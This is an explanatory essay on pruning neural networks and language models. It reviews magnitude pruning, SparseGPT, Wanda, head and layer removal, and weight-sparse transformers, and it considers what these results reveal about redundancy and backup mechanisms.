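The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used it on a 266,000-weight network that recognised handwritten digits. They trained the network, removed about 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained it again. They repeated this cycle many times.

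With 21% of its weights left, the network finished learning 38% sooner than the full network. Its accuracy didn't fall below the full network's until only about 3% of the weights remained. When Frankle and Carbin gave the remaining weights new random starting values instead of their original ones, accuracy fell below the full network's with 21% left. They concluded that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, which they call a winning ticket, whose starting values happen to suit training.

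Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets. If so, many weights would have been useful as extra chances at the start of training and need not form a second mechanism by the end. But a winning ticket has to be trained again before it works, so the experiment shows that a small network can learn the task, not that the large one had been using only those weights. The networks were also small image classifiers, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists scalability among the open problems.

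Repeatedly retraining a large language model takes too much computation, so researchers developed one-shot methods, which prune a finished model without retraining it. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) tested one such method on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model. Magnitude pruning preserved the model's accuracy only up to the removal of 10% of its weights, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. The SparseGPT method removed up to 60% of the weights, or more than 100 billion, with only a minor loss of accuracy.

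Magnitude is a poor guide to a weight's importance because a small weight may multiply a large input. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 100 contributes 10, while a weight of 1 on an input of 1 contributes 1. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input on some sample text, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output. According to *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes the compression of a Polish language model, Wanda does much better than magnitude pruning and about as well as SparseGPT.

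SparseGPT also considers whether other weights could do a removed weight's work. It takes one layer at a time and tries to keep the layer's output on sample text as close as possible to the original. Its score for the weight w on input m is

error = w² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

Here H is a matrix showing how strongly each pair of inputs varies together, and [H⁻¹]ₘₘ is the diagonal entry of its inverse for input m. The score is the squared error left after removing the weight and optimally adjusting all the others.

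| Method | Score for a weight | Are the other weights adjusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | Size of the weight | No |
| Wanda | Size of the weight × size of its input | No |
| SparseGPT | Error left after the best adjustment | Yes |

### Two weights in one mechanism

Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a weight of 1. Each input has an average square of 1, and their product averages 0.9, so they nearly always carry the same signal. Deleting the second weight removes x₂ from the sum, which gives an average squared error of 1. If we also raise the first weight from 1 to 1.9, the error falls to 0.19.

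SparseGPT's formula gives the same figure. The entry of H⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.26, and 1 divided by 5.26 is 0.19. If the two inputs were identical, raising the first weight to 2 would remove the error.

The second weight is almost entirely removable, even though both weights belonged to the same mechanism. The neuron performed one addition, and each weight supplied half of it. The pruning program changed the first weight, so the network did not repair itself. The success of SparseGPT on OPT-175B therefore isn't evidence of the Hydra effect or of backup heads.

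A weight can also be removable because its input was close to zero throughout the sample text. Wanda would give it a score near zero whether it was noise or part of the only mechanism for a subject the sample never mentioned.

Scoring weights individually in the intact model can also miss weights that become important only after others are removed, as happens with backup heads. SparseGPT partly avoids this within a layer by choosing which weights to remove from 128 columns of the weight matrix at a time, and adjusting the remaining weights before it scores the next group.

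Frantar and Alistarh found that larger models lose less accuracy than smaller ones when pruning removes the same share of weights from each. Larger models may contain more overlapping heuristics, or they may spread each function over more weights. The pruning results fit both explanations.

### Removing attention heads

In 2019, two studies found that many attention heads could also be removed. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel and co-authors (2019) removed a large share of the heads from trained translation models and from BERT, an early transformer for analysing text, without much effect on performance. Some layers needed only one head.

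In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave each head in a translation model's encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) a gate that could shut it off. They penalized open gates during training to leave a small set of heads that still translated well. For English to Russian, this removed 38 of the 48 heads and lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points.

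Pruning removed the heads with recognisable linguistic roles last. This order would be unexpected if the encoder's 48 heads were roughly interchangeable. It fits an encoder with a few specialised heads and many that contribute little, though some of the removed heads could still have been backups.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) shows how such a division could arise in a simple mathematical model. When the model has more heads than features to detect, one can remove nearly all the extra heads, leaving about one per feature. With 8 heads and 3 features, about 5 would be spare. Ordinary attention forces every head to attend to something, so heads with no relevant token to find attend to irrelevant ones and add noise. The spare heads in this model are not copies of the useful ones or alternative heuristics.

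Many attention heads can be removed from large language models too. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) cites research at the 66-billion-parameter scale in which removing about 70% of attention heads, or 20% of MLPs, had minimal effect on the tasks tested. But a head whose removal has little effect on one set of tasks may matter on another. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context.

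### Removing and swapping layers

A layer contains many heads and neurons, so deleting one seems far more drastic. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted whole blocks of neighbouring layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they compared the residual stream entering it with the stream leaving it:

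distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the block with the smallest distance, connected the layers on either side, and usually trained the shortened model briefly on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

The models' accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, stayed fairly level as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing.

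| Models | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

The easiest layers to remove were usually in the second half of the network, but not at the very end. In most models, the last layer changed the residual stream too much to be left out.

Lad and colleagues made smaller changes and did no retraining. They deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then measured the effect on a million tokens of text. The models retained 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models.

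GPT-2 withstood these changes better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant, but its layers also have fewer parameters, so each deletion removed less. They couldn't separate these explanations.

"The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs" suggests that the first layers combine tokens into words and names, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones combine many partial predictions, and the last ones sharpen the result. The later layers would then behave partly like an ensemble. As evidence, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" from the activity of neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens. Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one. This would also happen if each neuron carried a different part of a single computation, so it doesn't show that the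 neurons make independent predictions.

### Are deep networks ensembles of shallow ones?

The idea that layers form an ensemble came from research on image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks in which, as in a transformer, each block adds its output to what it received. With an input x and two blocks, f₁ and f₂, the result is

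output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

In a network with two residual blocks, information can pass through neither block, either one, or both, so there are four paths. Each extra block doubles the number, so a network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths. Deleting one block removes half of the paths and leaves the rest open. An older kind of network, without skip connections, has only one path, which runs through every layer.

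The experiments matched this explanation. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer network of the older kind reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network usually made no noticeable difference. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks, only about one path in a thousand remained, but the network still classified about 80% of images correctly, compared with about 94% for the intact network. Errors also rose gradually as they reordered more blocks.

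During training, almost all of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) came through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) found that a 14-layer network with several functions side by side in each block made about as many errors as a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters.

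Veit and colleagues say that these networks behave like ensembles but are not strict ones. In a strict ensemble, each member makes its own prediction and the network adds up these predictions. In the formula, however, f₂ receives x and f₁(x) already combined, and its response to the combination generally isn't the sum of its responses to each. The paths through f₂ therefore don't make separate predictions, unlike the heads in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed.

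A network that refines one answer step by step could also keep working after these deletions. Suppose each layer removes 30% of the error remaining in a running guess. After ten layers, 2.8% of the original error remains. Deleting any one layer leaves 4.0%, deleting five leaves 17%, and swapping layers doesn't change the result. Performance declines gradually, as it would in an ensemble, even though all ten layers run the same procedure and each works on the previous one's result.

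*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied Veit and colleagues' single-layer deletion test to a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. The paper takes Veit and colleagues' earlier results as strong support for the idea that neighbouring layers represent information in similar ways. That similarity fits gradual refinement as well as it fits an ensemble.

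Deleting a layer shows that most later layers can work without its output, and that the model doesn't depend on an unbroken chain of layers. It can't show whether the remaining layers contain many heuristics, several copies of one procedure, or further steps of the same refinement. Lad and colleagues cite self-repair as evidence of parallel paths, but rescaling and reduced suppression can produce self-repair without a second path.

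### What the scores conceal

Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B could lose nearly half of its layers with little effect on its MMLU results. But its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, began to fall as soon as they removed any layers, so the MMLU results don't show that the removed layers were unimportant.

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for the damage from removing deeper layers. Those layers might be needed for reasoning, or they might be needed for any long answer, because small errors could accumulate. To distinguish the two, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning before it answered the MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed level over a wide range of pruning, so long answers alone don't explain the damage. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than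 for recalling knowledge.

Average loss can also hide damage. After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

The removal of rare facts is especially easy to miss. Suppose the model needs a certain fact for one token in 100,000, and pruning raises the loss on that token from 0.1 to 10. The right token's probability then falls from about 90% to less than 0.01%. The model has effectively lost the fact, but its average loss rises by only about 0.0001. It could lose dozens of such facts while the average rose by only a few thousandths. MMLU might not detect this either, since it mainly covers exam-style knowledge. The pruning results therefore don't show how much rare knowledge the removed layers held.

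Retraining makes the results harder to interpret because it tests whether a smaller model can learn to do without a part, rather than whether the original model needs it. Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler method that removed the deepest layers except the last, without comparing their inputs and outputs. Accuracy on MMLU quickly fell to near chance as layers were removed, but after retraining, the simpler method did almost as well as the one that makes this comparison.

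They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers without teaching the model new knowledge. The healing text, at most 328 million tokens, was indeed small by pretraining standards. But the remaining layers could also have learned to do some of the missing layers' work, using knowledge they already had. In either case, the model needed its deepest layers until it was healed.

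Engineers often retrain much more than this. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* compresses a Polish model by combining pruning with distillation, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one. After such retraining, the final model's performance is weak evidence of which parts the original used.

### Do newer models use all their layers?

More recent studies have asked why so many layers can be removed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes what the later layers compute. Nearly all layers seemed to matter for predicting the next token, but those in the second half depended very little on one another. The researchers also compared the layers of a shallow model with those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding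 new steps.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across training methods and tasks of different difficulty. The paper describes its measures as somewhat unstable. These models date from 2024, so it remains uncertain how well the largest models of 2026 use their depth.

Some layers may be removable because of the way transformers keep training stable. In most models, each layer reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes research on the "Curse of Depth", in which the stream's values can grow rapidly from layer to layer. A deep layer's output is then small in comparison, so the layer passes on its input almost unchanged. Such a layer would be easy to remove because training had never made much use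 of it.

### Training with few connections

If dense models (those in which almost every weight is nonzero) spread each function over many weights, training models with few nonzero weights should produce more compact circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

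They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a target loss with everything else mean-ablated. Averaged across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

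The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. The first MLP layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the answer. Deleting only a task's circuit severely reduced performance, so the sparse models had no complete backup for these tasks.

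A compact circuit can still implement a heuristic that fails on some inputs. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The sparse model's rule fails on long lists because averaging is a poor way to count, not because other rules are missing.

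Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models trained this way need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. They haven't managed to scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones. The circuits for harder tasks also still spread concepts over several parts.

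The difference in circuit size suggests that dense models use many more connections than these tasks require. But the factor of 16 may overstate the redundancy, because the search removed neurons and other small parts rather than individual connections. Every part it kept in a dense model therefore kept its connections to the other remaining parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that removing connections directly would be better.

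Some evidence suggests that the sparse models learned the same methods as the dense ones. The same tokens were easy or hard to predict for both kinds of model, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. In another experiment, the researchers trained a sparse model together with a set of translations between its internal states and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

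*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, a far larger share than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. We therefore can't infer how many mechanisms a model has from the number of weights it can lose.

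Some redundancy remains even when a model has few connections. In the bracket-counting model, attention layers 2 and 3 both write the count to the same place in the residual stream, and one head in layer 3 does nearly the same thing as a head in layer 2. Setting layer 3's contribution to zero raised the average loss on ordinary code by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3's contribution can therefore be largely removed if layer 2's is increased to replace it, as with the two weights in the invented example. Both contributions are part of the same procedure for counting brackets.
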